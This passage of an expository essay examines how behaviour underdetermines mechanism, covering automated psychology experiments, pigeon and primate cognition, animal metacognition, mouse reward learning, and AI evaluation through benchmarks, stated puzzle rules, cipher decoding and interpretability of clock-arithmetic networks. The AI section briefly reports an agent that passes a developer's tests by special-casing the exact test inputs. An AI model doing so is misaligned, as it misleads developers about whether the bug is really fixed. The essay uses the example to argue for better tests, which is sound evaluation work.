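### Auto-psych

In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a similar system and gave it a different problem: explaining why some sequences of coin tosses look more random than others. Most people think a strictly alternating sequence of heads and tails looks less random than an irregular sequence of the same length, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

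Auto-psych starts with four models from earlier research and adds new ones as it goes. Before each experiment, it generates 100 to 300 pairs of sequences and calculates how much information each pair would provide about which model is right, much as in the forgetting example. After collecting people's choices, it looks for statistics on which the best model differs from the data and proposes models that might do better. It fits each model's free parameters to the data, whereas AutoCog compares its theories' predictions without fitting them.

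Auto-psych also passed a recovery test, including on "alien" models that no psychologist would propose, such as one in which sequences with more heads look more random. It did noticeably worse when Prystawski and colleagues removed the stage in which it criticises and improves its models.

They then ran the whole process on people three times, with three rounds of 40 participants in each run. Collecting the data for an experiment took between 25 and 48 minutes. The first run produced a clear improvement on the four starting models, the second produced two equally good new models, and the third produced one only slightly better than the best starting model.

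The best of the four new models accounted for 66% of the variation between pairs in people's average choices, compared with 56% for the best starting model. Because the answers varied randomly, no model could be expected to account for more than about 80%. In the best new model, people compare a sequence with a mental prototype that has a typical share of heads and a typical rate of switching. In both models from the second run, people add up evidence of randomness one toss or one streak at a time.

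These are different mechanisms, but the four new models made similar predictions. On a typical pair, no two differed by more than about 9 percentage points. If Prystawski and colleagues had stopped after one run, they would have had a well-fitting theory and no sign that another run would produce a different one. The combined data from all three runs favoured the prototype model over the best evidence-adding model by about three standard errors, even though auto-psych had not chosen any of the pairs to separate the winning models from different runs. A fourth round could start with all four new models and use the pairs of sequences on which they disagree most.

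## How has the problem played out in research on animal minds?

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana two or three metres above the floor of an enclosure that also held a small wooden box. One chimpanzee, after finding it out of reach, suddenly stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the banana, climbed up and tore the banana down. Psychologists have often cited this as a case of insight. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues got a similar performance from pigeons. They rewarded the birds for pushing a small box towards a target, and for climbing on a box to peck a toy banana. Then they put the box in one corner and the banana in another. A pigeon paced for a while, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked the banana.

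*Columban Simulation Project 2.0* (Scarf and Colombo, 2020) recounts the argument that followed. The psychologist Euan Macphail saw every reason to suppose the pigeon had solved the problem exactly as the chimpanzee had. Gordon Gallup, writing about a similar pigeon experiment on self-recognition, objected that you can train one species to copy another's behaviour without showing that the behaviour arose the same way in both.

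Köhler's and Epstein's experiments were *success tests*, which record only whether an animal solves a problem. Disputes about such tests are especially hard to settle with animals, which can't describe what they were thinking. Training them can take months or years, so many experiments have only a handful of subjects. And an animal would often be equally successful under any of the rival explanations.

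Scrub jays hide food, and if another jay was watching, they may come back later and move it in private. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, describe three explanations. The jay may reason that the other bird remembers the place and intends to steal the food. It may just have learned that food tends to disappear after other jays have been around. Or the presence of another jay may be stressful, and stressed jays may hide and re-hide food more. The jay would move its food under any of the three explanations, so an experiment that only tests whether it does so cannot tell them apart.

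### Would mathematical models help?

The philosopher Colin Allen argued in 2014 that research on animal minds relied on the wrong kind of theory. Most of its hypotheses used broad concepts, such as an animal's understanding of what another animal can see. Allen wanted mathematical models of the animals' mental processes instead, and predicted that without them the field would not last or develop.

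Robert Lurz, another philosopher, replied that the field had developed strongly for 35 years without making this change. He also worried that researchers who fully adopted Allen's advice would lose sight of one of their main aims, discovering the reasons for which animals act. A set of equations might predict when a jay moves its food without showing whether the jay did so because it took the other bird to be a thief. Lurz accepted that models could help check the predictions of the broader hypotheses.

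Most researchers still don't use computational models. Of the 319 who answered a survey that Voudouris and colleagues cite, 75 did. Modelling work gives some support to both philosophers. The stress explanation for the jays came from a simulation by Elske van der Vaart and colleagues, in which a stressed artificial bird behaved much like real ones in the laboratory. So a model produced a new explanation that researchers can test. But the match doesn't show that stress is the right explanation, because nobody expected the other two explanations to fail to account for the same facts.

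Johanni Brea and colleagues later built two models of how food-hiding birds remember what they stored, where and when. In one, the bird replays past experiences in its mind. In the other, it only links places and times with states such as hunger. Both models matched the behaviour of real birds, so this was another case of mimicry.

### Signatures instead of successes

In a conference talk, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (Taylor, 2015), the psychologist Alex Taylor argued that success tests had produced much debate and little progress. This view of the field's history is much gloomier than Lurz's. Taylor proposed looking instead for a *signature*, a pattern of errors, limits, biases or timings expected from one mechanism but not from its rivals. Taylor and colleagues set out the approach more fully in 2022 and recommended it for machines as well as animals.

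Scarf and Colombo had already used Taylor's idea to compare pigeons with primates on two tasks, the first of which was about number. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace trained two rhesus monkeys to touch pictures in order of how many items they contained, from one to four. The items varied in size, colour and shape, so the monkeys couldn't rely on something simpler, such as how much of the picture was filled. The monkeys learned 35 sets of pictures and then had to order pairs of numbers between five and nine, which they had never trained on. Damian Scarf and colleagues later gave four pigeons the same task, but with three pictures in each training set.

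In the second task, animals had to tell four-letter English words such as DONE from meaningless strings such as DMET. Six baboons learned to do this, and four pigeons later did too.

| | Primates | Pigeons |
|---|---|---|
| Number task: time to train | months | well over a year |
| Number task: correct with two new numbers | 74% | 73.6% |
| Letter task: time to train | a month and a half | two years or more |
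| Letter task: words learned | 81 to 308 | 26 to 58 |
| Letter task: correct with new words | 62.1% | 63% |

The success rates are almost identical, but they don't show how the animals succeeded. An animal that counted exactly and one with only a rough sense of quantity could both do better than chance with new numbers. But their errors should differ. An animal that counts exactly should find 8 against 9 as easy as 1 against 2, while one with a rough sense of quantity should find 8 against 9 much harder because the two numbers are so close in proportion.

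The monkeys and the pigeons both showed the second pattern of errors. They were faster and more accurate when the numbers were further apart, and they did worse as the ratio between the numbers approached 1. People show both effects when they compare quantities. This is good evidence that neither species was counting exactly, and the success rates alone could not have provided it.

In the letter task, baboons and pigeons showed three effects also seen in human readers. They were better at recognising words made of common letter pairs. They were better at rejecting a string when more of its letters would have to change to make it a word. And they tended to mistake a word with its middle letters swapped, such as DNOE, for a real word. DNOE shares no pair of neighbouring letters with DONE, so a bird that relied only on such pairs would have little reason to confuse the two.

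Scarf and Colombo concluded that pigeons and primates do not differ in kind on these tasks, although the training times show a large difference in degree. The difference in degree is better supported than the lack of a difference in kind, because with two monkeys and four pigeons, quite large differences in the pattern of errors could go unnoticed.

### What a shared signature leaves open

Even a clear signature can fit more than one mechanism. If an animal's accuracy in picking the larger of two numbers depends on their ratio, that counts against exact counting, but it does almost nothing to separate two other mechanisms. In the first, the animal's impression of a number typically misses by about 30%, whatever the number. It would pick the larger of 4 and 6 correctly 82% of the time, and the larger of 3 and 6 93% of the time. In the second, the animal represents numbers on a compressed (logarithmic)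 scale, on which 3 and 6 are as far apart as 4 and 8, and its impressions are equally noisy everywhere on the scale. With the same 30% noise, the figures would be 83% and 95%, and adjusting the noise would bring them even closer to those of the first mechanism.

A finer test, whether an animal's errors are symmetrical, might tell the two scales apart. An animal trying to match six items should overshoot by more than it undershoots on the compressed scale, whereas its errors should be symmetrical on the ordinary scale. In *Visual numerical cognition in pigeons*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had pigeons match displays by number and examined their precision on both kinds of scale. On the ordinary scale, they found that precision fell as the numbers grew.

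The philosopher Sepehr Razavi raises two objections to signature testing in a talk abstract, *Old ideas, new twist*. One is that good researchers were already doing it. Razavi's example is a 2016 study in which Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films of a person who was wrong about where an object was. The apes tended to look towards the place where the person expected to find it. An ape that expected people to go wherever the object really was would not have done this, so the direction of the apes' gaze ruled out one rival explanation. The objection seems fair, but it concerns who deserves credit for the method, not whether the method works.

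Razavi also doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. In the ape study, an ape might understand that the person has a false belief, or it might have learned that people search where they last saw something, without any idea of what a belief is. A rule about behaviour could directly use any cue that an ape could use to work out what someone believes, such as which way the person was facing. Philosophers call this the logical problem. A pattern of errors is also behaviour, so a detailed enough rule could in principle reproduce that too. In practice, such a rule becomes less plausible if researchers have to extend it after every new experiment, and it can't easily predict the next result.

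Halina (2024), in *Animal Minds*, endorses signature testing but argues that behavioural evidence often isn't enough, and that researchers should draw more on neuroscience and biology. The pigeons that learned words are a good example. *Orthographic processing in pigeons (Columba livia)* notes that a pigeon's visual system is organised differently from a primate's. So pigeons and primates either use the same process despite this difference, or use different processes that produce the same three signatures. Testing the birds on more letter strings might not settle which, but recording from their brains could help.

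### The monkey that declines to answer

Researchers have argued longest over *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own mental states, such as knowing that one doesn't know something. A typical experiment lets an animal skip difficult questions. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a task in which a macaque called Murph saw a box containing dots at one of 60 densities. Murph had to classify the 30 lowest densities as sparse and the 30 highest as dense. A correct answer earned food, and a wrong one led to a delay. A third response, "uncertain", brought up the next box with no food and no delay.

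Over about 3,000 trials, Murph chose "uncertain" mostly for densities near the middle, where mistakes were likely. People's responses often produce almost the same graph, and they explain that they felt unsure. The monkey may have felt unsure too, or it may only have learned that answering "sparse" or "dense" to middling boxes often leads to a delay, and come to avoid those boxes as it would anything unpleasant.

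Supporters of the second explanation have built mathematical models of it. In the version Smith and colleagues tested, the "sparse" and "dense" responses become less attractive towards the middle, where errors are common, while the third response is equally attractive everywhere. The animal makes whichever response attracts it most. The model has two free parameters, and its predictions were within 2 percentage points, on average, of the 180 response rates in Murph's data.

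Smith and colleagues report that fits like this have strongly influenced the field. Journal reviewers have recommended rejecting papers on metacognition because an associative model fitted the data, and one distinguished colleague described a conversion experience.

They then fitted a metacognitive model, also with two free parameters, in which the animal monitors its uncertainty and sets two boundaries. It answers "sparse" below the first, "dense" above the second and "uncertain" in between. The best-fitting boundaries were densities of 27.1 and 34.2, and the model's average error was 1.4 percentage points, slightly less than the associative model's.

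This small advantage doesn't favour metacognition, because the two models are practically the same. When Smith and colleagues fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, the average difference was about a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose the attraction of "sparse" drops below that of the third response at a density of 27, and the attraction of "dense" rises above it at 34. The associative animal will then choose the third response for every box whose density it perceives as between 27 and 34. A metacognitive animal with boundaries at 27 and 34 will do the same. Calling the underlying quantity "attraction" or "uncertainty" doesn't change the predictions.

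Smith and colleagues conclude that neither fit can settle the question and that researchers should stop treating the associative one as decisive. They also reject the idea that the associative explanation is better because it is simpler. Both models have two parameters, and supporters of association have had to propose a new cue each time an experiment ruled out the last one. Smith and colleagues think it more economical to explain the same pattern of results in two related species by the same process, which is a reason to expect monkeys and people to be alike but not a test of whether they are.

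They accept some modelling. In another experiment, monkeys learned a category of dot patterns and then judged new patterns. Exemplar models, in which the animal compares a new item with remembered examples, predict that it will sometimes reject even a perfectly typical item, because no item can be close to all of the examples at once. One macaque accepted typical items at the highest possible rate, and the exemplar model's predictions were consistently off by about 10 percentage points. Changing the model's parameters couldn't eliminate the predicted rejections, so the result counted against the model.

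### Experiments that went further

Several experiments have made simple avoidance a less likely explanation by withholding the immediate feedback or visible cues it depends on. In some, monkeys learned how they had done only after a whole block of trials, which made it hard to link a delay with a particular box. They still used the "uncertain" response sensibly. Others test memory, where no visible feature marks a question as hard. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes experiments in which macaques could decline a memory test. They tended to do so after long intervals, or when the experimenter hadn't shown them anything to remember.

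In another experiment with Murph's task, macaques had a second job to do at the same time. This disrupted the "uncertain" responses far more than the "sparse" and "dense" ones. Smith and colleagues argue that associative modellers cannot explain this, because in their models all three responses are reactions to the picture.

The result is a problem for those models, but it is less decisive than it seems. The models left out mental effort, so they made no prediction about whether a second task would affect all responses equally. A response can also demand effort without involving any awareness of doubt. Smith and colleagues accept this last point. They think the evidence supports a basic ability to monitor uncertainty, which need not include the conscious doubt that people report.

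Earlier experiments on rats had given unclear results. In *Rats use memory confidence to guide decisions*, Joo, Liang and colleagues (2021) replaced the yes-or-no choice of whether to decline a test with a bet of variable size. A rat chose between places from memory, then bet some of its time on the choice. A larger bet brought a larger reward if the choice had been correct. Rats bet more time after correct choices than after wrong ones.

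That result alone could have many explanations, so Joo and colleagues also built a model of how the rats' memories change over time and used it to predict both the choices and the bets. This is a harder test than fitting each separately, because the same memory has to account for two kinds of behaviour. Predicting both makes it less likely that the bets reflected something unrelated to memory, such as a general mood, but it is weaker evidence that rats assess their memories. A strong memory might directly make a rat choose well and wait longer, without the rat evaluating anything. As Gamboa argues of such models in general, a good fit alone doesn't identify the process.

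Studies of whether rats look for information they lack have also had mixed results. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* reports that rats looked behind them much more often in a task where they needed to see what was there than in one where they didn't. But a pilot study is titled *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*.

### When the size of the effect mattered

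An experiment on mice shows how much more we can learn by measuring the size of an effect than by asking only whether it is present. Researchers have long known that animals and people learn more from each experience when the experiences are spread out. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, asked how much more they learn.

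Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone, and about a second later they received a drop of sugar water. Burke and colleagues counted how many pairings it took before a mouse began to lick when it heard the tone. One group waited 60 seconds between pairings and needed 94 on average. For a group that waited 600 seconds, there were three possibilities:

- If spacing no longer matters beyond 60 seconds, these mice should also need about 94 pairings, which would take almost 16 hours.
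- If spacing helps a little, they might need 85 or 90.
- If learning per reward is proportional to the time between rewards, they should need about 9.

They needed 8.8. In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist in the group, recalls that the group had expected its first experiments to prove the proportional rule wrong. If the researchers had recorded only whether longer waits helped, any number clearly below 94 would have counted as a success, and the second and third possibilities would have looked the same.

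Burke and colleagues then tested other intervals. The table's last column shows the interval multiplied by the number of pairings, which is roughly how long the mice trained before they learned.

| Time between pairings | Pairings needed | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
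| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The training time mice need to learn hardly changes when pairings are anywhere from 30 to 600 seconds apart. Mice given twenty times as many rewards in an hour learned no more. This rule of constant training time fails when pairings are an hour apart, where it predicts that mice will learn after 1.3 pairings.

### Why the time between rewards might matter

In the most widely used theory of this kind of learning, *temporal difference learning*, an animal constantly predicts future rewards and adjusts its predictions when they turn out wrong. The brain chemical dopamine is thought to carry the error. How much the animal learns from each error is a free parameter, so the standard theory gives no reason to expect a proportional rule. Burke and colleagues tried a version in which waiting itself can become associated with reward. They also tried an older theory,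 called SOP, in which the mental representations of the tone and the reward need time to recover after each use. Both theories can explain why spacing helps, but at the best parameter settings the researchers found, the mice should have needed more total training time under either theory when the rewards were further apart.

Their own theory, ANCCR, does imply the rule. In this theory, the animal looks back each time it gets a reward and updates its estimate of how often the tone came first. It then uses Bayes's theorem to turn this into an estimate of how often the tone leads to a reward:

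P(reward given tone) = P(tone given reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

For this to work, every term has to cover the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is an hour, an animal that gets a reward every minute makes 60 updates, so each should count for about a sixtieth of the estimate. An animal that gets a reward every ten minutes makes six updates, so each should count for about a sixth.

The longer intervals differed from the shorter ones in several other ways, so Burke and colleagues tested separately whether these differences explained the faster learning. Mice with long intervals got only six rewards a day, which might have made each one more exciting. But mice that got six rewards a day at 60-second intervals learned no faster than the ordinary 60-second group. Keeping them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards made no clear difference either. Mice with 600-second intervals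 still learned quickly even when they heard other, unrewarded tones about once a minute.

Every tone had led to a reward, so it was still unclear whether the time between rewards or the time between tones was responsible. Burke and colleagues therefore played the tone every 60 seconds but gave sugar water after only half of the tones. If the time between tones sets the learning rate, mice should need about 91 rewards to learn. An earlier theory, based on the ratio of waiting time to trial time, also implies that the number of rewards should stay the same. If the time between rewards sets the rate, mice should need about 44, and they needed 45, with a standard error of 4.

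The direction alone would have counted against the first two accounts, which predict no change. The number also matched almost exactly what the proportional rule predicted, using values already fixed by the earlier groups.

Another prediction was less accurate. Some mice with 600-second intervals also got chocolate milk twice between the drops of sugar water. The rule predicts that these mice would need about 27 pairings if all rewards count and 8.5 if only sugar water does, but they needed 12. Burke and colleagues suggest that mice partly treat the two sweet liquids as the same. This is plausible, but they added the explanation after seeing the result.

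The evidence for the rule is stronger than the evidence for ANCCR. Burke and colleagues compared theories using a measure of fit that penalises free parameters, and it favoured ANCCR over SOP by about 500,000 to 1. But when they made the standard theory's learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, ANCCR's advantage shrank to about 16 to 1. They object, fairly, that nothing in the standard theory justifies this change, though someone could still find a justification.

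Burke and colleagues therefore looked for a difference that didn't depend on the learning rate. In the standard theory, once the tone makes a mouse expect sugar water, its dopamine should dip whenever the sugar water doesn't come. In ANCCR, a missing reward means nothing to the mouse until the link between tone and reward is well established, so the dip should appear later. In the mice that got sugar water half the time, dopamine began to rise at the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip appeared only after about 107. They accept that the standard theory might also explain this, if mice learn that a reward is coming before they learn when.

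## What does a correct answer show about how an AI system reached it?

Most tests of AI systems are success tests, like Köhler's test with the banana. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks. A system's score is usually the percentage it gets right, which doesn't show how it reached its answers.

*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives the example of two AI agents that fix a bug in a developer's code. One works out what kind of mistake caused the bug and corrects it. The other adds special cases for the exact inputs in the developer's tests. Both repairs pass every test, but the second may fail on new inputs.

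Researchers therefore can't tell from the score which method an agent used, and they need another measurement that would differ between the two. Sometimes a small change to the task provides one. Cherep and colleagues mention a 2023 study of walking robots, in which Raffin and colleagues compared learned controllers with a simple one that repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores the robot's sensors. The simple controller was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors were noisy, the learned controllers did much worse and the simple one kept working.

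### Recall, shortcuts and general procedures

A language model can get a question right because both the question and the answer were in its training text. This is hard to rule out, since the training text includes much of the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can raise a model's score. A model can also piece an answer together from similar questions, or use a shortcut, which is a feature of the question that happens to go with the right answer. Or it may have a general procedure that would work on any question of that kind.

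The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed these possibilities in a 2025 lecture, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She thinks AI researchers should work more like psychologists who study babies and animals, by designing control experiments to check for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.

Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine, because he could perform even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. These yes-or-no results were decisive because a horse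 that could do arithmetic wouldn't need the questioner to know the answer.

New controls can also raise doubts about a finding even when the original study had controls. In 2007, researchers reported that infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill, and not for one that had pushed it down. They had tested several other explanations, but another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped. When this second group varied the bouncing, the infants' choices seemed to follow it, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, infants chose each puppet about half the time. The original researchers disputed this, but in 2024 a repeat of the study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

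Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the same approach to an AI benchmark. Other researchers had found that GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well as people or better on analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Lewis gave people and GPT models similar problems with a reordered alphabet or one made of symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. So the models weren't using a procedure that worked equally well with any alphabet, though they may have had one that worked only with the familiar order.

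Failures can mislead as well. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn against both crediting AI systems with abilities they lack and missing abilities they have. Researchers once thought that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects, because they did badly when someone used a container to move a reward behind a screen and then showed them the empty container. The container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

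Language models have had a similar problem with long numbers. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. When a model adds 100100100 and 999999, the tokens in the two numbers may not line up. Models did much better at arithmetic when researchers reduced this problem, so the earlier errors were partly due to the format.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

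One way to learn more from a correct answer is to ask for the rule behind it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), from Mitchell's group, did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave three AI models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection that covers 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers wrote each colour as a number and asked the models for both the finished grid and the rule.

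The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and rules that didn't fit them. They compared the models with people from an earlier study, who had seen the puzzles as pictures.

| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
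| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, where numbers stood for colours, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the least common numbers. This gave the right answer only because of the numbers that happened to stand for the colours.

The difference between models and people may be smaller than it looks. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the share of such rules for people would rise to about 26%. People also never saw the number codes, so they couldn't have used them. The researchers accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts with the numerical version, but nobody has tested this. Still, the rules are good evidence against crediting models with humanlike abstraction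 because of a high score on that version, as others had done.

The argument depends on whether the models used the rules they stated. In over 90% of the cases the group examined, the grid matched the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. A match is weak evidence when the grid is correct, because many rules can produce a correct grid. It is better evidence when the rule and grid are both wrong, since few other rules would produce the same mistake.

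A model's rule for a given puzzle also varied between runs. When the group ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category across all three runs in only about 55% of the eligible cases. The overall percentages stayed about the same, so they describe a mixture of methods, much as Klahr's 66 ms per dot did.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of numbers, the scores erred in the other direction, understating how often the models found the intended rule. The best model, o3, produced 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, so they could have the right rule and still get the answer wrong.

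### Ten grids for each rule

Another way to test whether a system has found a general rule is to have it apply the rule more than once. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids that follow the same rule. They tested several open-weight models, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right.

If the model had found the correct rule for 63% of the puzzles and always applied it perfectly, it would have solved all ten grids in those puzzles and none in the others. If instead it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would almost never have solved all ten in a puzzle.

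| | At least one grid correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rule or no success | 63% | 63% |
| Separate gambles | almost 100% | 1% |
| Observed | 93% | 23% |

The observed figures rule out both extremes. On most puzzles, the model solved some grids but not others. It may have had a rule that covered only part of the puzzle, or had the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. Testing one grid per puzzle would have given much the same average score without revealing this partial success.

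Unsolvable puzzles don't seem to be the main reason, because for 69% of the puzzles at least one of the models solved all ten grids. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids 2% of the time with three examples per puzzle and 58% of the time with 24. This fits the idea that the network had been learning partial rules, since more examples rule out more of them, but networks tend to improve with more training data anyway.

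### What a shifted alphabet can reveal

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, went further and predicted how accuracy should change with task difficulty. They gave GPT-4 and two other models words in a code that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The models had to decode seven-letter strings letter by letter, writing out each step, for every shift from 1 to 25.

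A model that reasons exactly should always be right, whatever the shift. A model that reasons in noisy steps should do worse with larger shifts, because it has more chances to make a mistake. It might also take the shorter route around the alphabet, since going back 25 letters is the same as going forward one. A model that relies on recall should do best with the shifts it has seen most often. The most common by far is 13, which people use online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

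Suppose that moving one letter by one place goes wrong 1% of the time. Shifting a seven-letter string by 12 places takes 84 such moves, and the chance that all of them go right is 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%.

| Process | Shift 1 | Shift 12 | Shift 13 | Shift 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy, always backwards | 93% | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| Noisy, shorter way round | 93% | 43% | 40% | 93% |
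| Recall | fairly low | very low | highest | very low |

Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25. No single process in the table predicts this pattern. The fall and recovery fit noisy reasoning that can shift letters in either direction, and the jump fits recall. A shift of 13 is especially informative because it is both the hardest and the most familiar, so noisy reasoning predicts low accuracy and recall predicts high accuracy. A shift of 1 is both easy and familiar, so success there would do little to distinguish the two.

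GPT-4's mistakes provided further evidence. To undo a shift of 22, it could go back 22 letters or forward 4. Its wrong letters were often the ones that going back 4 would give, as if it had used the shorter shift but in the wrong direction. This pattern of errors is a signature in the same sense as the pigeons' errors with number.

The probability of the answer also affected the model's accuracy. With a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of common words such as "mariner" but only 26% of nonsense strings. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the model combined noisy reasoning with recall and a preference for probable answers. There is good evidence that all three influences matter, but weaker evidence that the model moved along the alphabet one letter at a time. A network that looked up pairs of letters, and was less reliable for letters further apart, could produce a similar curve.

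The written steps didn't settle how GPT-4 reached its answers either. For common words with a shift of 13, it gave 70 correct answers out of 100, but in 55 of those 70, at least one letter in the written steps was wrong. For example, it might write S, T, A, Z and then answer STAY. With a shift of 4, this happened in 34 of 53 correct answers. So the final answer often didn't follow from the steps.

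The written letters still helped GPT-4 reach the answer, even when some of them were wrong. When the researchers told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about what it was with no steps.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. If a newer model decodes every string correctly, its curve will be flat, which could mean either that it reasons exactly or that it has memorised all 25 shifted alphabets. Researchers would then need a harder version of the task, perhaps with a scrambled alphabet the model had never seen.

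### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can record everything that happens inside an AI model, which they can't do with a crow. In *mechanistic interpretability*, they use these records to try to work out what procedure a network follows. Small networks that do clock arithmetic are a good test of this approach because people already understand the task completely.

On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because we start again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way on a clock with 59 numbers. The networks learned to represent the numbers as points around a circle, but the researchers concluded that different networks combined the points in different ways, which they called the clock and the pizza.

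In the clock procedure, the network adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, the same direction as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points.

In the pizza procedure, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The numbers 10 and 3 add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoint lies on a line through the centre that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line, and each sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

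This fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles it was 91%.

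Both kinds of network can do the task essentially perfectly, so right and wrong answers can't separate them. The strength of the answers can. A network gives every possible answer c a score and chooses the highest. For numbers a and b on one circle, the two procedures predict these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between successive numbers. For the correct answer, the last term is 1 in both formulas, so the clock score is always 1. The pizza score still depends on how far apart a and b are. On the ordinary clock face, its value is 0.71 for 5 + 8, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7.

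Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure that is near 0 if the distance between the numbers explains most of the variation in the correct answer's score, and near 1 if it explains almost none. It was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network.

They also measured whether small changes to each of the two input points had the same effect on the scores. The effects should match in the pizza procedure, because the network uses only the average of the points, but they generally differ in the clock procedure, because the network multiplies the points together. The similarity was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.

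The distance measure uses only the network's output scores, so it resembles the behavioural measurements in earlier sections. Like Bower's error counts, it can distinguish procedures that have the same success rate.

### One procedure or two?

Later researchers disagreed about what they had found in the same kinds of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more general procedure.

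The networks' method resembles a way of finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each group of neurons favours some of the possible answers, and only the correct answer gets strong support from all the groups. The match is approximate because the remainder method can't split a prime number such as 59 into smaller factors.

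McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two search programs that are written differently but visit the same places in the same order. Whether the programs use the same procedure depends on how much detail the description includes. On this view, Zhong and colleagues could be right that the networks differ in detail but wrong to treat their procedures as unrelated.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock procedure occurs naturally in these networks. They examined groups of neurons in the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong's group, in the layer where the difference should appear. In a clock network, the points for all pairs of numbers should lie on a circle, because only the sum matters. In both networks, the points filled a disc, as the pizza procedure predicts. The neurons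 in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together.

This is good evidence that the networks are more alike than they had seemed. Their output scores still differ, at 0.17 and 0.85, so they may still do something different with the disc. Researchers disagreed about how many procedures there were even though they had every weight in these networks and could run them as often as they liked.

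### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual interpretability tests can single out one explanation for even a tiny network. They trained networks on simple logical tasks such as XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

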